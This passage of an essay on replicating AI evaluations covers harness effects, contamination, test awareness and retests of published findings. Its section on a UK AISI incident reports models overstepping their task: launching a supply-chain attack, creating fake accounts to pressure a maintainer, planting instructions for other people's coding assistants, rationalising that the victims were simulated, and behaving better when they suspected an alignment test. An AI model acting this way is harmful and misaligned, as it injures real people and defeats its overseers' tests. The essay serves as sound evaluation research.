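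The new design thus produced the reverse of the order that OpenAI reported. OpenAI's figures may still be correct for its own cases, but the result casts doubt on the wider claim. This evidence has two limitations. First, Astra may have attacked more often because it had concluded that nobody could come to harm. It wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for Sol. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks still went beyond its instructions, and OpenAI's claim was about scope. Second, AISI was studying an incident of its own and had not named OpenAI's claim as its target, so the comparison was made after the fact. At present, the evidence suggests that Astra stays in scope in some kinds of scenario and often leaves it in others, but nobody has yet identified what makes the difference.

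### Scores that depend on the setup

A test can give very different results even when the tasks stay the same. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra with two versions of the harness, the program that passes the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other version, a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works on a problem before it acts.

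| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Raising the effort setting from medium to maximum adds 24 points with the standard harness but hardly changes the score with the adapter. The gap between the two setups appeared again in November, when the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that the model achieved the perfect score only with the adapter.

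OpenAI had found the cause of the gap in an older model. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games, so they kept the model's reasoning between moves and turned on a setting that condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which Sol solved all six levels with the new settings, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

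Which score is right depends on the claim. A person playing these games remembers what she tried a minute ago, so a harness that discards most of the model's reasoning may underestimate what the model can do. A customer whose software works like the standard harness will get results closer to the lower score. The standard harness also treats all companies' models alike, which matters for comparisons. It is a problem when an announcement gives a score without describing the setup. Developers also have a strong incentive to look for a faulty setup when a score is low but very little when it is high, so such corrections will mostly raise scores.

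Under Desai and colleagues' definitions, a new harness changes only the implementation. If that alone can move a score by 37 points, the setup might also explain a failed conceptual replication, which changes much more. Outsiders can guard against this by first running the developer's original test in their own setup. If they can't get near the reported score, they should find out why before blaming the model for failing the new tasks.

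The result can also depend on the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. For the weakest model, the share of families solved at least sometimes was 80 percentage points higher than the share solved consistently.

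Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴), so the lower score does not necessarily reveal a hidden defect. The stricter rule tests whether a company can rely on the model to read simple pictures, which needs different evidence from the claim that the model can read them. The usual single-try score measures neither ability nor reliability, since it is lower than the best the model can do and higher than what it does every time.

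The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Choosing questions this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, and the exam does show that *Spatial-IQ*'s rule about easy cases has limits, since leading models sometimes fail on questions with nothing wrong in the wording.

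### Replaying a single incident

Some important claims about models start from one event. In July 2026, UK AISI found that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had run the test 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off, and a model took unauthorised action in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to its own Claude Mythos 5, which was run 43 times.

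In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It submitted a malicious change to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. No harm resulted. In text it wrote during the task, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

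An obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 attacked because it took the maintainer for a simulation. The record of one run can't settle that, since nobody can see what the model would have done with better information. The experiment that UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces, and that Järviniemi and colleagues describe in full, was a way to find out:

1. The researchers took the record of the run up to the moment before the malicious submission and produced a summary of it. Models routinely continue from such summaries in long tasks, because the full record no longer fits into the text they can process at once.
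2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the replies from websites and tools, so nothing the model did reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.
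5. They repeated all this with different random selections of the additions.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harmful. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 31).

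So a mistaken belief about the maintainer does not explain the attack, at least not by itself. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model's conclusions lean towards whatever lets it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

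The replay also let the researchers put other models in the same position. Six of the seven tested, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

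The results were rather different in the 100 new scenarios. Mythos 5 again attacked most often, attempting delivery in 60 per cent of runs, but Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none, though both had frequently attacked in the replay. This is probably because the replay gives a model a summary of Mythos 5's work in which an attack is already under way, while in the new scenarios the model has to come up with the attack itself. The replay supports the claim that Opus 5 "carries out supply-chain attacks", but the new scenarios barely do. Both results fit the more exact claim that Opus 5 often continues an attack it has apparently begun but rarely starts one.

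In Desai and colleagues' terms, the replay is close to a repetition of the original run, with simulated tools in place of real ones. The new scenarios use a different design to test a general claim about Mythos 5, and the results support it. But the same institute ran both, so neither counts as an independent replication. Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident, and AISI is giving METR, an outside evaluation group, access to the records for a further review.

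### Test questions in the training data

A model may do well on a test because it has seen the questions before. Lin gives the example of personality questionnaires whose items appear word for word on the web. A model that completes one may be repeating familiar associations. Mitchell also warns of "approximate retrieval", the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term for piecing an answer together from similar questions and answers in the training text.

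Outsiders can't search a closed model's training text, so they have to look for signs in its behaviour. One sign, mentioned earlier, is that open models trail further behind on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones. Another is a drop in score after a change that should not matter. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies such as "If abc changes to abd, how should pqrs change?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis posed the same kind of problem with an invented alphabet, in which some letters had changed places or symbols replaced letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and several later GPT models did substantially worse.

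The human results make this experiment convincing because they show that the new problems were not simply harder for everyone. The problems might still have been harder for the models for some irrelevant reason. A tester could check this by asking the model which symbol follows which in the invented alphabet. The GPT models tested are now old, and we can't assume the finding holds for current ones without a new test.

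Testers usually guard against leaked questions by writing new ones and keeping them secret. Kelly and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch and have released only about a fifth of them. Questions sent to a closed model don't stay fully secret, however, because they reach the provider's servers. ARC Prize calls the set it uses for such models "semi-private". It is safer to write fresh questions for each round of testing or use a program that generates new puzzles every time, but the scores are comparable only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Measuring how much leaked questions raise a score requires separate experiments that deliberately put them into the training text.

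### Doubtful match between test and ability

Even if no question has leaked, a model may get the right answer without using the claimed ability. Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models a simplified version of an earlier ARC test. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The group also asked for the rule in words. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. In the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples but missed the concept the puzzle was about.

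Asking for the rule takes little extra work in a test, and here it revealed something that the score did not show. The answer is not conclusive, because the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. The AISI replay shows the risk of relying on a model's statements. If the researchers had only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable, the model would have said that the attack was harmful and out of scope, and they might have concluded that the model was safe. Lin reports a related problem with questionnaires, where some models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

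Lin argues that researchers can only justify a particular interpretation of a test's scores, and that they have to justify it again when the test-taker changes from a person to a language model. Stronger claims require more evidence. If a psychologist uses a model to sort texts, it is mostly enough to show that the sorting is accurate and consistent. A claim that the model is anxious would also need evidence that it has something that could properly be called anxiety, and that this produces its answers.

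Psychologists deal with doubtful matches by changing the suspected feature and leaving the rest alone. In 2007 a team reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill over one that pushes it down. A second team noticed in 2012 that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the pusher, the babies preferred the pusher. The original team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal less clear. In 2024 a study in 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more babies and found no significant preference. Mitchell tells this story because such exchanges are rare in AI research, where a team typically publishes a score and then starts on something else.

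### Models that recognise a test

A language model may act differently if it identifies its situation as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition that distort results in opposite directions. A model may misbehave more than it would in reality if it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, because no one appears to be harmed, and less if it concludes that its alignment is being tested.

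Both occurred in their study. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The more encouraging findings are hard to interpret because models may recognise the test's purpose. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs in the 100 scenarios. Anthropic's later models did so much more often and attacked much less. The researchers say they can't tell whether the later models became safer or just better at spotting tests.

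The available remedies are partial. Testers can make simulations more realistic, which AISI is working on. They can also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, either by reading the reasoning it writes while it works or by asking it afterwards what it thought the task was for. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned while working that the task might be an alignment test, but when asked, it identified the task as at least partly one in 45 per cent of cases. The question may have prompted the idea. AISI had access to the full text of every model's reasoning, which most outsiders testing a closed model lack.

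Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that everything was simulated. The model was right about that in their experiments, but in the original incident Mythos 5 had written the same about real people. A model's belief that nobody is real is a weak excuse for bad behaviour, because the belief can be wrong in a way that suits the model's task.

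### When a test finds nothing

A single success shows that a model can solve a problem or carry out an attack, provided that the tester recorded it correctly and the answer was neither a lucky guess nor memorized. If the model never succeeds, that may be because it can't or won't, but there are many other possible explanations.

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something in a proportion *p* of cases, the probability of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it never occurs in *n* runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 runs that is 1 per cent, which could mean 10,000 occurrences in a million uses. If the model recognised the test in nine runs out of ten and behaved well for that reason, only 30 runs are informative, and the limit rises to 10 per cent.

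Repeating a test does not correct a fault that affects every run. GPT-5.6 Sol could have failed the same ARC-AGI-3 game a thousand times on the official harness. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for text in AISI's scenarios, so its attack rate of 8 per cent might have been higher in a longer test. Models can also score zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero for attempted delivery, but Opus 5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, which might be absent the next time. UK AISI also raises the possibility that, in its sabotage tests, a sophisticated model would act only when confident of success.

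A positive result shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. The replay showed that Opus 5 can continue an attack, but the new scenarios suggest that it would rarely begin one.

A negative result is more informative when another model has shown the behaviour in the same test. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60 per cent of AISI's runs, so the scenarios evidently give a model both the opportunity and some reason to attack. This makes Opus 5.5's zero more informative, but it would be stronger evidence if Opus 5.5 had not so often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

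## Retesting published findings on other models

Researchers often discover something about one or two language models and publish it as a fact about language models in general. Other teams can repeat the experiment on whatever models they have access to. If the claim is general, the choice of model is an implementation detail, like the choice of test questions, and repeating the experiment on another model is a direct replication. If the claim is about one model, testing a different model does not replicate it. Researchers often do not specify which kind of claim they are making, so they can easily dismiss a failed replication by saying the finding was only about their own model.

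### Prompting techniques

From 2022 on, several teams reported that a small addition to a prompt changes how well a model reasons. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested five of these reports on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They chose 750 questions by hand from five collections because many published questions contain mistakes. They then compared each model's accuracy with and without the addition.

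| Technique | Addition to the prompt | Original result | Average change in accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 36% better on average | 0 points |
| ExpertPrompting | An instruction to answer as an expert | GPT-4's answers judged better 48.5% of the time | +1 point |
| EmotionPrompting | A plea such as "This is very important to my career" | 115% relative improvement | +1 point |
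| Sandbagging | A description of the user as very educated or very uneducated | Worse answers for the uneducated user | −1 point for both |
| Re-Reading | The question a second time | 2.5 to 2.7 points better | Significant gains for the two Llama 3 models only |

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the original claims either are wrong or do not generalise. These are very different conclusions, and the same one does not apply to all five claims.

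The EmotionPrompting claim was exaggerated from the start. The original team tried 11 phrases and emphasised the gains from the best one. Using only the team's published results, Vaugrante and colleagues calculated that the average phrase brought a relative gain of 4.4 per cent on the tests behind the 115 per cent figure, and 2.6 per cent across all the tests.

Chain-of-thought prompting may have stopped helping because the models changed. GPT-4o's responses averaged 531 characters without a request to reason step by step and 931 with one. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to reason this way by default. If so, the comparison is between reasoning and longer reasoning, and the original finding could be true of the models of 2022 but useless for later ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often did not write out its reasoning unprompted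 and still gained no significant benefit from the prompt.

For Re-Reading, the retest was too small to settle the matter. Suppose a model answers 85 per cent of the questions correctly. With 750 questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 750) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

A true gain of 2.7 points would then reach statistical significance only about three times in ten. Claude 3 Opus gained 2 points. Vaugrante and colleagues count this as no significant improvement, but it is also roughly the gain expected from the original paper's results.

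Vaugrante and colleagues call their experiments conceptual replications, but most are direct replications under Desai and colleagues' definitions, since they keep the design (asking each question with and without the phrase) and change the questions and models. The retest of ExpertPrompting is an exception because it measured only whether answers were correct, whereas the original team had another program judge their overall quality. An answer can be clearer and more helpful without being more accurate, so this failure to replicate is only weak evidence against the original claim.

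The version published in 2025, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, adds two older models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and a sixth technique, in which the model first rephrases the question. It again reports few significant differences.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist, tested it in language models with 40 stories about false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories for the study, so that no model could have memorised them. In a typical story, a person finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the model has to say what the person thinks is inside.

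Kosinski also wrote control stories in which the person's belief is true. In his 2024 paper, a model scored on a task only if it got the story and all its controls right. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, and the older model davinci-003 solved 20 per cent. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives the figures from an earlier preprint as 90 and 35 per cent.

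In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered some of the stories so that the characters no longer held a false belief. In one, the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed it was chocolate. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists Ullman's work as the only replication of Kosinski's study and records it as failed.

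*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents Kosinski's side of the dispute, noting that Ullman altered two of the 40 tasks and that the model that failed was davinci-003. By Kosinski's count, this model also failed most of the tasks. Ullman's result is good evidence that davinci-003 did not keep track of beliefs, but it does not refute the claim about GPT-4, which passed most of Kosinski's true-belief controls.

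It is also unclear what the altered stories test. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2025 analysis in which models made far fewer of these errors when the story spelled out the physical consequences of the change, for example that a person can see through a transparent bag. Some of the failures may therefore have come from missing those consequences rather than from an inability to reason about beliefs.

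Ullman kept Kosinski's format and changed the stories, so his test is closer to a direct replication than a conceptual one. The 2024 paper *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* departed further from Kosinski's method. It gave GPT and LLaMA2 models a range of tests, including irony, hints and faux pas (remarks that offend by accident), and compared their performance with that of 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, which supports Kosinski's result with different materials.

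On tests of recognising faux pas, GPT-4 did badly and LLaMA2 beat the human participants. Follow-up tests varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the remark would offend, and showed that both scores were misleading. LLaMA2 apparently had a bias towards saying that people didn't know things, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. GPT-4 could draw the right inference but tended not to commit to it.

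The remaining dispute is about how models solve these tasks. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask for more tests of simpler explanations such as associative learning, like those done in research on animals. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on one classic task to a general ability to detect divergence. That ability would presumably work equally well on an outdated photograph and an outdated belief. If this is right, Kosinski's scores replicate but the name he gave the ability is too specific.

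### Reports of injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice changes to their own internal states. His main experiment had four steps:

1. He asked a model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represented "bread".
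2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. While the model read the question and answered it, he added the pattern to the activations at one layer, meaning one of the successive stages of the computation.
4. He counted a success only if the model said that it noticed something, named the right concept, did so before it had otherwise mentioned the word, and wrote coherently.

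At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The standard Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

Outsiders cannot repeat this on the same models because Anthropic does not give them access to the activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used the same design on two large open-weight models, with 821 words in place of Lindsey's 50. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 control trials. For coherent answers, the results varied greatly with the layer, as the table shows.

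| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% |

This direct replication reproduced half of a claim about language models. The models often detected an injection but rarely identified the injected concept. When Qwen named an unrelated concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its answer, it reported injections about as often, but with injections in later layers it mentioned the right word much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that continued injection then pushes some answers towards the right word.

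Their controls cast some doubt on the detection too. At many layers, an injected model was about as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one setting without this problem, Qwen still said 29 per cent of the time that it could feel its hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald still believe there is an effect. But they have withdrawn part of their first interpretation. They had taken the lower rate of yes answers to questions about another model as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. They then found that a longer prompt about the model itself lowered the rate just as much.

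*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can at least partly identify an injected concept. In its experiments, the injection ended before the model was asked to pick the concept from a list of nine. The model's answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). The paper leaves open whether the model uses the same mechanism to identify the concept as to detect an injection.

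An independent researcher ran 400 trials on Llama 3.1 405B with two concepts, and the model never met all four of Lindsey's conditions. It also gave no false alarms in 80 controls. The researcher suspected that something in Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks.

The choice of layers is a simpler explanation for the null result. The researcher injected the concepts at layer 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way through the model, because that depth had worked best in Claude, and later tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results with Llama at layer 30. At layer 80, Llama named the right concept in only 0.7 per cent of coherent answers. At that rate, 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6 per cent of the time (0.993⁴⁰⁰), and stricter conditions for success make zero even more likely. The researcher also used compressed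 weights to save money. The null result shows that Lindsey's settings do not carry over to Llama, but it does not show that the effect is absent.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition to Lindsey's experiment in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some word, but its activations were not altered. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were always true together, so a correct answer could not show which of the two the model had detected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original comparison, but often labelled the new trials as injections. Even when "a manipulation of the text" was one of the possible answers, the models could not reliably tell text manipulations from injections.

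This is a conceptual replication, and it weakens Lindsey's interpretation but does not dispute his data. It is uncertain whether the result applies to Claude, because in another of Lindsey's experiments Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly and also name a concept that he had injected while they read it. They may therefore be better at separating the two. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that developers could train models to pass their test. Training does affect performance on the original task. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one team fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms.

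### Refuted, or true only of the first model

A few well-run retests that fail refute the claim that a phrase improves reasoning in language models generally, but no number of failed retests on other models can refute the claim that some model can notice an injected concept. Most claims fall between these two, so when a retest on a new model fails, the original result may have been a mistake, or the two models may really differ.

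Deciding between them requires going back to the first model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems that may make this impossible for closed models.

The first is that providers update models, sometimes without an announcement, and withdraw old ones. In a 2023 study, accuracy at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now gone, so nobody can check the finding about them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that guarantees lasting access to old versions.

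The second problem is telling whether a result is due to the model itself. Users of a closed model send text to a product that may also contain hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. If the product does arithmetic well, the model may be good at arithmetic or the product may be using a calculator. Two products with the same score may therefore contain very different models.

The third is that providers withhold information. Most do not reveal the probabilities a model gives to different words, and none that Michaelov and colleagues know of reveals internal states. A good test of grammar compares the probabilities a model gives to a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. Outsiders can ask a closed model which sentence is correct, but that also tests whether it can answer questions about grammar.

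The table summarises which conclusions Michaelov and colleagues think each kind of model can support.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can verify, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate what a model does | Only in principle, if researchers can deal with the version problem | Yes |
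| Compare models | Only in principle, if they can deal with versions and credit | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if they can deal with all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues recommend using open-weight models wherever possible. This is good advice for studying language models in general, because others can repeat the work on exactly the same weights. It does not help much with a company's claim about its own closed model, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers who study how products affect people usually have to test those products.

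### Software engineering studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tested how often studies that use commercial LLMs can be reproduced. They examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five were complete enough to run. The team ran each one up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, but partly reproduced two.

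The failures varied in size. One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 per cent of a set of Python programs into other languages. In 15 new runs, 95 per cent of the results lay between about 46 and 55 per cent. Another paper had found that adding certain information to the prompt improved summaries of code, but in the new runs it made them worse for two of the three programming languages. In the most successful case, on a program that sorts computer log messages, 25 of 32 scores matched and most of the others were close.

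These were attempts at dependent reproduction, but the model could have changed in the meantime. The translation study did not record which version of GPT-4 it used, so nobody can tell whether its figure was wrong or the model was different. Ten of the 18 more promising papers also did not specify the model version in their code.

Most of the obstacles were unrelated to closed models. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, and another 15 supplied too little to be useful. Angermeir and colleagues consider only the withdrawal of models, which affected five of the 18, to be specific to commercial language models. Sixteen papers had an ACM badge certifying that others could reuse their materials, but half of them did not meet the badge's requirements a year later.

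The sample is small and covers one provider. The team also chose not to ask the original authors for help. With their help, it could probably have filled in some of the missing code, but not restored a withdrawn model.

### How independent the models are

Models that share web text, training methods or one another's outputs can all be wrong in the same way, so the same result from seven models may not amount to seven independent confirmations. For example, two of the models that Vaugrante and colleagues tested are different sizes of Llama 3. Another, Vicuna, is an earlier Llama model fine-tuned on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so it is related to both Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Only the two Llama 3 models showed significant gains from Re-Reading, so those gains are better counted as one confirmation than as two.

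*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they shared neither. Goel and colleagues (2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve.

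Some of this agreement would occur even between models developed independently. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, for people as well as models, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree because they all give the correct answer. The measurements also come from models that are now old, and if the trend has continued, current models are more alike.

A simple formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra models. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average result is as precise as the average of

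*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent models. With seven models and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 3.2 models. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.75, and adding more models with the same correlation could never bring it above 2.

The injection experiments include an example of a shared error. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama. Lindsey reports that it was also one of the two words that a version of Claude Opus 4, trained to refuse less, most often claimed to detect when nobody had injected anything. A researcher who saw models from three companies all report "apple" might reasonably conclude that they had detected it. The reason for the shared answer is unknown and may differ between models, since Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name a word, and Llama gives it 0.01 per cent.

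Shared training also weakens the evidence from repeated failures to replicate. If several developers have taught their models to reason step by step without being asked, telling the models to do so will add nothing in any of the retests, and these results amount to one finding about current training methods. Disagreement between closely related models is more informative, because their common background cannot explain it. A team that can test only a few models learns more by choosing ones with different training text than by adding relatives of those it has already tested. But it can check how much the texts overlap only if the developers have published them.

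## Training experiments at smaller scale

Tests of finished models rarely show what caused a behaviour. Suppose the company in the earlier example says its model became good at mathematics because the training text included worked solutions. A direct test would train one model with the solutions and one without. Outsiders can't do this at frontier scale, but they can with small models. Two of the four forms of conceptual replication that Desai and colleagues list work this way: checking a capability with less data, and checking an architecture in a smaller model. The results bear on the company's claim only if the worked solutions affected its large model as they did the small ones.

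### Three substitutions

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, start from the experiment researchers would run if computing cost nothing. They would train many models with a change to the recipe and many without it, and calculate

effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it

If models trained with the worked solutions solved 87 per cent of the problems on average and models trained without them solved 80 per cent, the effect would be 7 percentage points. Nobody can afford to run this experiment at frontier scale, so researchers replace part of it with something cheaper, and each replacement needs its own assumption.

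| What researchers replace | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Training a model with 1 billion weights instead of several hundred billion | The change has the same effect at both sizes, or its effect varies with size in a predictable way |
| The intervention | Fine-tuning a finished model on worked solutions instead of including them in pretraining | Both ways of adding the solutions have the same effect |
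| The outcome | Measuring how probable the model finds the correct solutions instead of how many problems it solves | The change affects both measures in the same way |

Using a smaller model threatens external validity because the result may not hold at the size that matters. Using an easier intervention or outcome threatens what König and colleagues call construct validity, because the researchers may then answer a different question from the one they asked, even if they use the large model itself.

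To find out how much a model reveals about private documents in its training text, privacy researchers often fine-tune it on such documents, repeating each one several times. In pretraining, a model usually sees a document only once and tends to forget what it saw early on, so these experiments overestimate how much a pretrained model leaks. A developer who trusted them might give up some performance for unnecessary protection. Substituting an outcome that is easier to measure can also mislead. Some researchers estimate a model's score on a long test from a small selection of the questions, but König and colleagues report that these estimates fail for the best models.

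Small training experiments can separate causes that are hard to separate by comparing released models, because the researchers decide what changes and keep the rest of the recipe fixed. Comparing released models requires no training, but those models differ in many ways at once. For example, newer models need much less computation to reach a given test score. They have newer architectures, and their developers have also increasingly chosen training text that resembles the tests, so either difference or both could explain the improvement.

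### How scaling laws work

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a large model's results from those of smaller ones. The result it predicts is usually loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.3.

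In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models and their training texts grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues used such curves in 2022 to work out the best balance between model size and amount of text, in a study known as Chinchilla, whose fit outsiders have since disputed. A simple version of the formula, which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use, is

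loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *C*^*α*

*C* is the number of operations in training. Researchers fit the curve's constants, *E*, *A* and *α*, to their small runs. *E* is the loss that would remain however much computation they used, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose outsiders train three models with 10¹⁷, 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations and measure losses of 3.60, 2.80 and 2.40 (invented numbers). The first hundredfold increase in operations lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If each further hundredfold increase brings half the previous improvement, the loss will fall to 2.20 at 10²³ operations and 2.10 at 10²⁵. With ever more operations it would approach 2.0, so *E* is 2.0, and *α* is about 0.15 because 100^0.15 is about 2. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and rental prices, the largest of the three runs would cost about $1,600, and the run at 10²⁵ operations about $16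 million.

Three runs are the minimum. The formula has three constants, so it can fit three such points perfectly whether or not the law is true. Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in the measured losses. If the third loss had been 2.42, the same calculation would give 2.15 at 10²⁵ operations instead of 2.10.

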